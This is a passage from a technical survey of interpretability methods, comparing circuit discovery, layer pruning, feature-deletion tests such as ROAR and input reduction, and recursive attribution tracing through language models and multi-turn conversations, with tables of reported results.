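Rescoring changes nothing when effects add up, so any advantage ACDC has on such a network must come from something else, such as using exact patches instead of gradients. InterpBench's own test models learn their circuits through training, so their components may interact more than those in the compiled versions. Even so, a benchmark built on these programs is a weak test of whether one round of scoring misses anything.

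On compiled networks, a method's results can also depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement value. When ACDC patched in values from corrupted inputs, it performed poorly on both compiled networks that Conmy and colleagues tried. It recovered the full circuit at any threshold above zero when it patched in zeros instead.

### Redundant edges

Chen and colleagues tested the disputed point more directly by building a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed an AND, OR or ADDER gate. With noising, edge attribution patching, ACDC and edge pruning all found both heads of the AND and ADDER gates. On the OR gate, edge attribution patching found neither head, while ACDC and edge pruning each found one. Which one depended on the search order in ACDC and on the starting weights in edge pruning. Learning a mask thus has the same limit as greedy removal, because one head is enough to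 reproduce the output and the pressure towards a small circuit removes the other.

They then applied the methods to GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They ran each method with noising alone, denoising alone and both. To combine the two, edge attribution patching adds a gradient estimate from the clean run to one from the corrupted run, ACDC adds the two changes in divergence, and edge pruning averages two separately learned masks.

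In the deletion test for completeness, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for edge attribution patching. Denoising also made that method's circuits clearly more faithful, but it barely changed the faithfulness of the circuits from ACDC and edge pruning. This fits the toy result, where a faithful circuit needs one sender from each OR gate and only one-step noising could miss both. Scoring in a second reference state therefore corrects much of the weakness of one-step scoring, without having to remove anything.

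Chen and colleagues also sorted the edges of ACDC's IOI circuit into gates. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that an induction head depends on. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates. Since one round of scoring measures an ADDER edge at full strength, the number of OR gates a method misses can exaggerate how much of the output it fails to explain. The labels are approximate because they are reliable only when the noising and denoising circuits have about the same number of edges.

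### A filter followed by a learned mask

Combining the two approaches can save time. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use edge attribution patching with a lenient cut-off to discard edges that look unimportant. They then convert the remaining edges' scores into starting weights for edge pruning, which makes the final selection. They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small, removing about 94% of edges, and measured accuracy against the hand-found circuit.

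| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The hybrid nearly matches edge pruning in 46% less time, though it still takes about 400 times as long as one-step scoring. It also keeps the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, while attribution patching at the same circuit size loses some of them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to cooperation between heads, since the S-inhibition heads matter through their influence on the name-movers and so score low individually.

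That explanation is doubtful for at least one of them, head 8.6. With ABC prompts, noising this head alone lowers the margin by 1.21, more than noising any single name-mover does. The problem is more likely that a head's effect is divided among many edges, each with a small score. Syed and colleagues found that the scores of edges leaving S-inhibition heads were centred on zero, while the scores of edges leaving the name-movers were mostly well away from zero.

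Gu and colleagues do not report whether edge pruning alone keeps the same heads. If it does, mask learning is responsible for keeping them, and the filter only saves time. The filter also has a drawback, because an edge it discards cannot return. A dormant backup with a score near zero would be among the first removed.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, scores a ranking by how its circuits behave instead of how much they overlap with an answer key. It covers 12 model-task combinations, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In their tests, attribution and mask learning were the strongest circuit-finding approaches. In a shared task on the benchmark later that year, Mondorf and colleagues improved on individual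 methods by combining scores from several of them. One of their combinations started edge pruning from integrated-gradient scores, much as the hybrid above does with plain attribution scores.

The main measure starts from the logit difference L between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to a counterfactual one. If a circuit keeps k parts and takes all other values from the counterfactual prompt, its faithfulness is

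f(k) = (L_k − L_0) / (L_full − L_0).

The benchmark's CPR score is the area under f as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1.

By September 2026, Matryoshka attribution was first on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across the individual combinations of model and task. The method computes its mask as

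α = σ(S + c_k),

where S contains the learned scores, σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and c_k makes the weights add up to the randomly drawn budget k. Training produces a single ranking for every circuit size, whereas older mask methods need separate training for each size. Arora and colleagues put the cost of such a sweep at about 50 times that of their own method.

A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits shift the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the full model does, so it doesn't show that they match the model well. A circuit can overshoot the full model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small. The ranking is very good at finding parts that push towards the answer, which is a different task from describing everything the intact model does.

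The measure also gives more weight to large circuits. Circuits with less than a tenth of the parts make up only a tenth of the range of sizes, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 because its faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes every part. Arora and colleagues therefore add a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer higher, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. Compactness cannot exceed 1, and it gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka attribution also does well on compactness, so exaggerated logits don't fully explain its lead.

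### Why the ranking of methods changes

Each definition of success rewards a different set of edges.

| Measure | What raises the score | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a hand-found circuit | Choosing the edges that earlier researchers chose | Real edges that they missed |
| Faithfulness | Reproducing the model's output | Missing senders of OR gates |
| CPR | A larger logit difference | Missing parts that oppose the answer |
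| Completeness, tested by deletion | Destroying the behaviour | Missing senders of AND gates |

Greedy search can score lower on overlap with a reference circuit and still produce a faithful circuit. If the reference includes both senders of an OR gate, ACDC keeps only one and gets no credit for the other, although the second would add nothing to faithfulness. Any method that optimises a single performance measure also tends to drop parts that harm performance. For example, ACDC recovered the negative name-movers only with KL divergence and very low thresholds.

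Also, more damage from deletion does not always mean a more complete circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with values from ABC prompts, which lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Judged by damage, the 26-head circuit would look more complete than all 144 heads together.

### Repetition, direct optimisation and computation

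Most comparisons between circuit methods change several things at once. ACDC differs from edge attribution patching in that it measures effects exactly, keeps earlier removals in place and often uses a different output measure. A better result for either method is therefore weak evidence about the effect of repetition alone. A fair control would patch every edge exactly in the intact model, then remove all the low-scoring edges at once. Syed and colleagues ran this control only on Docstring because it took too much computation on GPT-2 small.

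Matryoshka attribution offers a closer comparison because stopping it after one step of plain gradient descent gives integrated gradients, so any gain over integrated gradients comes from further training. In an extended version of the benchmark, Arora and colleagues gave all the methods 5,000 steps and theirs still performed best, so extra computation alone does not explain the advantage there.

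Training could still help for two reasons. Each step scores the parts while the mask partly suppresses others, which is the benefit advocates of iteration have in mind. Each step also improves the logit difference that the benchmark measures. The training objective closely matches CPR, because training draws circuit sizes uniformly and CPR weights every size equally on a linear scale. A method trained on nearly the same quantity it is tested on should beat one that isn't, even in a network with few interactions.

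### Layer pruning with and without rescoring

Research on making models smaller provides a cleaner test. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compare two procedures for removing whole layers from language models, both using the same score. The one-shot procedure scores every layer once and removes the lowest-ranked 25% together. The iterative procedure removes the lowest-ranked layer, rescores the rest and repeats until it has removed the same share.

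Their preferred score for a layer is the fraction of the model's accuracy above chance that disappears when that layer is missing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance),

with any accuracy below chance counted as chance. For comparison they use cosine similarity, which rates a layer as unimportant if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after pruning, in per cent. For each benchmark, they scored layers on its training data and tested the pruned model on its test data.

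| Benchmark | Accuracy score, one-shot | Accuracy score, rescored | Cosine score, one-shot | Cosine score, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.2 | 49.6 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| BoolQ | 52.2 | 84.0 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| HellaSwag | 74.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| PIQA | 79.5 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 72.9 |
| Winogrande | 66.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
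| MMLU | 53.2 | 63.0 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
| Average | 60.6 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 59.5 |

With the accuracy score, rescoring brings the average close to the unpruned model's 70.0. More than half the gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and without it the average improvement is about 3 points. One-shot scoring does better on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA, though only the HellaSwag margin exceeds half a point. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that differences between training and test data may be responsible, and note that a greedy sequence of removals doesn't necessarily lead to the best final set.

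With cosine similarity, one-shot scoring did better than iterative scoring on six of the eight benchmarks. Cosine similarity is computed only from a layer's own input and output, so removing a layer can change only the scores of later layers. In practice those scores change little, so rescoring adds little information.

The paper also tests five other scores. When its results are averaged over the eight benchmarks, rescoring raises accuracy by 2.8 to 6.4 points for four of them, a gradient estimate and three measures of change in the model's output. It lowers accuracy by 0.6 points for the fifth, perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. Even with rescoring, all six of the other scores have a lower average than the one-shot accuracy score.

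Hinostroza and colleagues tracked how the importance scores of blocks in Mistral-7B (each an attention layer with its MLP) changed as they removed blocks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the eight of 32 blocks selected by one-shot scoring left an accuracy of 0.22. Rescoring after each removal selected a different set of eight and left an accuracy of 0.44. Block 17 went from moderately to highly important once later blocks were removed. Block 31 became less important after block 23 was removed, perhaps because it had been correcting that block's errors. Attention heads show the same two kinds of interaction, redundancy and dependence.

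Rescoring required 228 single-block tests instead of 32. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because developers often fine-tune a pruned model to repair the damage. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B models with a quarter of their layers removed performed almost equally well regardless of which method chose the layers, and even random removal was competitive.

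## Removing input features and scoring again

The layer-pruning experiments rescored a network after removing some of its parts. Researchers can also leave the network whole, mask some of the words or pixels in its input, and score the ones that remain. Redundancy causes the same trouble here as it does inside a network, and so do altered inputs unlike the training data.

### Two words that each suffice

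*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses the example review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to identify it as positive. If a classifier normally relies on "great" alone, a score that marks only "great" is correct. But the classifier may still give the right answer when "great" is masked, because "liked" can take over as a backup head would. A test that requires accuracy to fall will then wrongly reject the score.

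Retraining makes this more likely. The original classifier can still perform well without "great" only if it has also learned to use "liked". A new classifier trained on reviews with "great" masked will probably learn to use "liked" even if the original could not, because that clue is still in the data.

### ROAR and Recursive ROAR

The usual test of an attribution method is to delete the top-scoring features and measure how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of this fall can occur because the altered inputs differ from the training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average value. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%,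 so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a model and score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring share of each image's pixels with an average value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the results with those for random pixels.

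On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than random scores. But ROAR ranks the pixels only once. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Recursive ROAR, from Madsen and colleagues, repeats the scoring as well. It masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model and uses the new model to score the remaining tokens. It then masks the next 10%, and continues until no tokens are left. In the film review, the first round would mask "great" and the second could mask "liked". On an artificial problem with 16 features, four of them carrying the same signal, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

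Madsen and colleagues applied it to eight text datasets with two models, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. They drew one curve of performance against the share of tokens masked in order of importance, and another for random masking. The score is

100 × (area between the two curves) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked).

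A score of 100 means performance falls to its minimum at once, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. The table shows half the datasets. SST contains film reviews, SNLI is a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Diabetes consists of hospital records, and bAbI-3 has artificial questions that require three facts.

| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
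|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST, RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes, LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes, RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated gradients ranks first on SST but last on bAbI-3, and it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Some figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for gradient × input on Diabetes with RoBERTa runs from about 24 to 77.

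Rescoring changed the results most clearly on Diabetes, where the records are long and repetitive. Plain gradients beat random masking there only under Recursive ROAR. A further experiment masked tokens one at a time, with retraining and rescoring after each. With integrated gradients and RoBERTa on Diabetes, performance was 65% after masking about 51 tokens in one step, but 55% after masking only ten one at a time. With plain gradients on bAbI-3, it was 65% after masking about 30 tokens in one step and 30% after masking ten one at a time. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since rescoring after a token is removed can find its substitutes.

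Leaked labels might also contribute. Both versions of ROAR score the features that support the correct answer, so the choice of what to mask can reveal that answer. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, a retrained model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. In a few cases, accuracy rose as more tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

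### What retraining changes about the question

When the model is retrained, the test measures how much information about the label remains in the data. The original model may have used only some of the label information in the full data, and none of what the test removed. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe a type of model on a task rather than any particular trained model.

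*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a ranking can do well on ROAR without containing any information about the model. In its example, an input consists of two independent coin flips and the label is the first. The rankings mark the first flip as important for half of the models and the second flip for the other half. ROAR removes the marked flip, so the label stays in the data half of the time. Replacing every ranking with a fixed one that always marks the first flip improves the ROAR result, because the label is then always removed. The fixed ranking is the same for every model, so it can't explain any of them.

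They found a similar effect in real images. Blurring an attribution map adds no information about the classifier, yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of smoothing did so in 74. This is probably because blurred maps lead to the removal of solid patches. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained model was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so when the removed pixels are scattered, the remaining ones preserve much of what was lost. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that remove neighbouring pixels together, whether or not the model used them.

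### Models trained to accept missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked inputs beforehand. They leave half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They can then run the same cycle of masking and rescoring as in Recursive ROAR without changing the model's weights.

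This fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary performance on any of 16 datasets, although the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two of the artificial ones. To check that masked inputs had become familiar, the researchers compared the model's internal activations on them with those on a validation set masked at random. They masked the tokens that each attribution method chose, because these could form stranger patterns than random masks. The activations consistently passed this test only with the special fine-tuning. Passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar, but models with ordinary fine-tuning failed an easier test. With every token masked, they did worse than always guessing the most common label.

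The next table compares the results with Recursive ROAR's on the same scale. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn. Its absolute version ranks tokens by the size of the effect, and its signed version starts with the tokens that support the answer.

| Score | Film reviews, Recursive ROAR | Film reviews, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
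| Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | – | 54.9 | – | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | – | 171.3 | – | 136.0 |
| Beam search | – | 187.3 | – | 139.2 |

Signed scores can exceed 100 because using them to choose which features to mask removes the evidence for the right answer and leaves the evidence against it, which pushes the model towards the wrong one. Beam search looks for the most damaging masking order. Its lead is small and comes partly from optimising the quantity that the test measures.

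The higher figures for gradient methods do not prove that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more accurate. The two columns come from different models, and retraining in Recursive ROAR introduces leakage that the newer test avoids. Masked fine-tuning may also change what the model relies on. A model often trained on reviews without "great" may learn to use "liked" as a substitute. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where they thought dropout might have produced the backup heads. The test is therefore valid for the model trained this way, but its results may not apply to an ordinary model.

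### Deletion tests in 2025 and 2026

The ROAR papers and their masked successor tested models that are now dated (image classifiers, LSTMs and RoBERTa). More recent work still faces the same two problems, redundancy and unfamiliar inputs.

*TempShap* (2026) tests redundancy directly in time-series forecasting. Its data include two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target, plus six features of pure noise. The test measures how much of the loss from removing both copies a method credits to the pair. When the copies were highly correlated, the paper's method, a variant of Shapley values, credited the pair with about the full amount. When the correlation was only 0.20, its results were indistinguishable from the comparison method's. Considering features in combination can thus solve the problem of two equivalent words without removing the first and scoring again.

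Deletion curves are less informative on their own. In *MCIR* (2026), the curves for several methods converge as more features are removed. The paper notes that correlated features may be compensating for the missing ones, but that the curves cannot show whether they are. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted features. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how replacing features with black pixels or mask tokens can cause erratic predictions, inflated confidence and unstable scores.

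*H-Sets* (2026) rejects ROAR because of the computation needed for retraining, and instead uses a variant called ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings. That makes the altered images less strange, but blurring also improved the ROAD result in 76 to 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) produces attributions by optimising the deletion and insertion curves, so a good curve is no longer independent evidence that the attribution is right.

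### Several reasons for one prediction

An older approach uses repeated masking to find out whether a prediction has more than one sufficient basis. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a smallest set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when an average value replaces everything else. Their search has four steps:

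1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least, then test all the remaining features again. Continue until every feature is masked.
2. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output passes the threshold. These features form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another.
4. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold.

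If either of two groups of features is enough, as in an OR gate, the search returns two subsets. If the model needs both, it returns one subset containing both groups. For a text of 100 words, the first step alone takes 5,050 runs of the model.

On beer reviews that an LSTM rated for aroma, the median subset contained 3.9% of the words. The same researchers also ranked words by masking each one once in the full review, then added words from the top of that ranking until the output passed the threshold. This took 5.1% of the words, and rankings from integrated gradients took 7.7%. The first two methods both measure the effect of masking, so the difference between them comes from rescoring. The median individual effect of the words chosen by the repeated search was also about half as large, which suggests that it found words that work in combination.

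Most reviews had only one or two subsets, and DNA sequences in a second experiment usually had one, so complete alternative reasons were uncommon in these models. The count may be too low, though, because the subsets cannot share features, so two reasons that both depend on the word "aroma" would count as one.

Computer-vision researchers use a similar cycle, called adversarial erasing, to outline whole objects when their training images have only a label such as "dog". A classifier's attribution map often covers just the most distinctive part, such as the head. Once the head is hidden, the next map may cover the legs or body, so the combined maps cover more of the animal. Some versions retrain the classifier after each erasure. If erasing continues after the whole dog is hidden, the maps spread into the background. That is an error if the aim is to outline the dog, but the classifier may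 actually use grass or a lead as evidence.

### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradients to find the least important word in an input, removed it and scored the remaining words again. Their method, called input reduction, repeats these steps for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They found that the remaining words were often nonsense, even though removing the least important words should leave the important ones.

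Input reduction cut one question about a paragraph of text, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues applied the method to questions about paragraphs, questions about images and SNLI sentence pairs. The reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw the reduced versions. When they had to choose between a reduced version and the same number of words kept at random, they picked the reduced version only about half the time.

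The scores changed sharply as words were removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although the only word removed in between was unimportant. In another, about where the Broncos practised, the first word removed was "Broncos". The model remained confident, although no one could tell from the remaining words which team the question meant. That fault was visible in the first round of scores, but Feng and colleagues argue that a single round would not reveal other faults, which appear only after several removals.

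### Real evidence or unfamiliar inputs

Input reduction may show that the model never needed most of the question. The paragraph stayed intact, so the model may have been picking the most likely answer from the paragraph. Datasets also contain shortcuts. In the Recursive ROAR experiments, RoBERTa scored 71% on SNLI with one of the two sentences masked, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. A model with a different design also gave the same answer as the original model on 81% of the reduced SNLI inputs.

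Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) make the strongest case for this reading in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly masked pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until only 5% of the pixels remained. People correctly identified 19% of the resulting images.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy of ResNet20, % |
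|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5 |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3 |

The researchers conclude from the fourth row that the selected pixels contain real patterns that hold across the dataset. Leakage could also explain the result. The original classifier selected the pixels in each test image to support its own prediction, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction. A new classifier that learned to recover the prediction from the arrangement would be about as accurate as the original, which matches the table.

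The selected pixels also transferred poorly between classifiers trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The 2020 paper attributes this to images containing many valid patterns, with each network learning different ones. The drop could equally mean that the search exploits quirks of a single network. Each step keeps the version of the input that best preserves the prediction, and hundreds of such steps can produce an input that suits one network unusually well. Feng and colleagues make a related comparison with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

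Training on incomplete inputs helps to separate the two explanations. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs while keeping their answers to full ones. On the paragraph questions, the average reduced length rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions had no such effect. Since the models could become less confident on fragments and still answer full questions equally well, at least some of the nonsense depended on how they handled fragments. But the training directly penalised confidence on nonsense, so some increase in reduced length was bound to follow.

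In the CIFAR-10 experiments, dropping a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient subsets larger and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers describe this as only a partial remedy, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs explain some of the effect but perhaps not all.

The tests on the masked language models from 2024 do not show whether unfamiliarity with missing words explains confident answers after input reduction, because they removed the most important words first, while input reduction removes the least important. Running input reduction on such a model would be a stronger test. If one or two odd words still produced a confident answer, unfamiliarity would be a much less likely explanation.

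## Tracing influence backward through intermediate steps

Recursive tracing attributes an output to intermediate steps, then attributes each of those steps to earlier ones. Masking words and scoring again always leaves some doubt about how the network treats damaged inputs. Recursive tracing can avoid that doubt because it can leave the network and the text unchanged. How much the extra rounds add depends on whether the intermediate steps are numbers inside the network or words the model has written.

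### Chains of linear steps

In the chain x → h → y, where h = 2x and y = 3h, an input of x = 1 gives h = 2 and y = 6. Attributing y one step back assigns all 6 to h, and attributing h's share one step further back assigns all 6 to x. A single backward pass multiplies the two slopes, 3 and 2, and then multiplies the result by x, which also gives 6. Both procedures apply the chain rule.

Single-pass and step-by-step attribution give the same total for any number of nodes, provided that every step is linear. Each path from x to y has a score, the product of the slopes along it times x, and a backward pass returns the sum of these scores. Suppose h = 2x and y = 3h − 5x, with x = 1. The total for x is 1 under both procedures, but step-by-step tracing also shows that +6 comes through h and −5 through the direct link. In a linear graph, tracing step by step therefore separates the total into paths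 but doesn't change it. A backup component that contributes nothing until another component is removed still scores zero under both procedures.

Listing every path quickly becomes impractical as a network grows. A network with twelve layers of ten nodes, where each node connects to every node in the next layer, has a trillion paths from the first layer to the last but only 1,100 connections. A backward pass visits each connection once, while a method that lists paths has to prune them.

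Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trace paths in this way. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that they train to give the same output with only a few active units, called features. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (what it writes · what the later feature reads),

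where the dot product depends only on the weights and so is the same for every prompt. The method finds the largest contributors to a feature, repeats the search for each of them and discards the rest at every step.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) keeps the original network and makes it linear by holding every attention weight and neuron activation at its value from the normal run. Its algorithm, UNPACK, passes credit back from the output and splits each attention head's share equally among the head's queries, its keys and the values it copies. UNPACK drops any credit below 0.001 when listing paths, but it computes the input tokens' scores exactly, without listing paths.

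The named paths contain information that a single total score per head lacks, such as whether one head influences another through its queries or its keys. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found by patching that the S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads through the name-movers' queries. When Chen, Plaat and van Stein traced back from the name-movers, the S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace of the query branch, with a median rank of first. In the key branch, they appeared in 48% of traces, with a median rank of tenth.

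UNPACK's token scores are no better than those of Information Flow Routes, an existing method that also passes credit backward. In a test that removes tokens in order of importance, UNPACK scored 0.085 and Information Flow Routes scored 0.084. High credit also doesn't guarantee that a component has a causal role. Components in the first layer received high credit both on prompts with the task and on matched prompts without it, so they seem to act as a constant background. Detecting this required the matched prompts, because tracing further back on the original ones would not have revealed it.

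### What frozen attention leaves out

The best-known graphs of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are features and the edges are the contributions of one feature to another. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

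To keep the edges linear, these graphs treat each attention pattern as a constant, so they show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) says that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model copied the name. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small would also disappear from such a graph, because their main effect is to change where the name-movers attend.

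The remedy is to attribute the attention score as well. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of what is present at each of them. If the query position contains features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key position contains features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score is

Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ), plus bias and error terms,

where W is the head's matrix for comparing queries with keys. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs by size. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, which tells them whose attention to explain.

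In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of every other head, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads were compensating, as in the self-repair experiments. If so, backups complicated the intervention test, even though tracing had found the mechanism in the intact model.

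The method explains attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, because of the softmax. Finding the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere still takes manual inspection. Heads may also be the wrong parts to trace. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, and the pieces from attention layers typically span several heads. The paper builds attribution graphs from these pieces instead.

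### Text that the model writes and reads back

The chain-rule argument fails when an intermediate step is generated text. To generate each token, a language model computes probabilities for the possible tokens, and a program selects one and adds it to the model's input. No derivative passes through this selection, so a backward pass from the final answer treats every earlier token as fixed.

Suppose a user gives an order number, the assistant repeats it in a summary, and the final answer copies it from the summary. Masking the user's message but not the summary may hardly change the probability of the answer, because the number still appears in the summary. The message then scores close to zero, although the assistant could not have written the summary without it. The first round of scores doesn't measure what made the summary likely. Recursion does, so it can find the message's influence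 where one round misses it, without removing anything.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. In their example, an airline's customer-service agent tells a customer in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". That claim rests on turn 24, where the agent decided the customer was eligible. The decision combined a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance record in turn 9, which the agent had looked up using an ID from turn 3. One round of attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance.

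Tokengeist, a recursive tracer, follows the three highest-scoring turns in each round. It scores individual sentences and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. The model does not write tool results, such as the output of a database lookup, so it has no attention weights for them. Instead, a fixed rule links each result to the assistant turn that called the tool, and tracing continues from there. At the end, the program keeps only the links that score at least 85% of the highest score at their step.

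In the airline example, the trace reaches the customer's statements in turns 23 and 3. Any method that scores earlier text can supply the sentence scores. The simplest version averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. The tracer works on transcripts from other models, so an open model can trace a conversation that a closed one produced.

### Separating recursion from the tool links

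The benchmark that accompanies Tokengeist has 3,970 target passages from 685 conversations in two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each target has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest chain behind a target averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench. Source recall is the share of original sources that a method reaches, and Edge F1 combines precision and recall for the links between turns.

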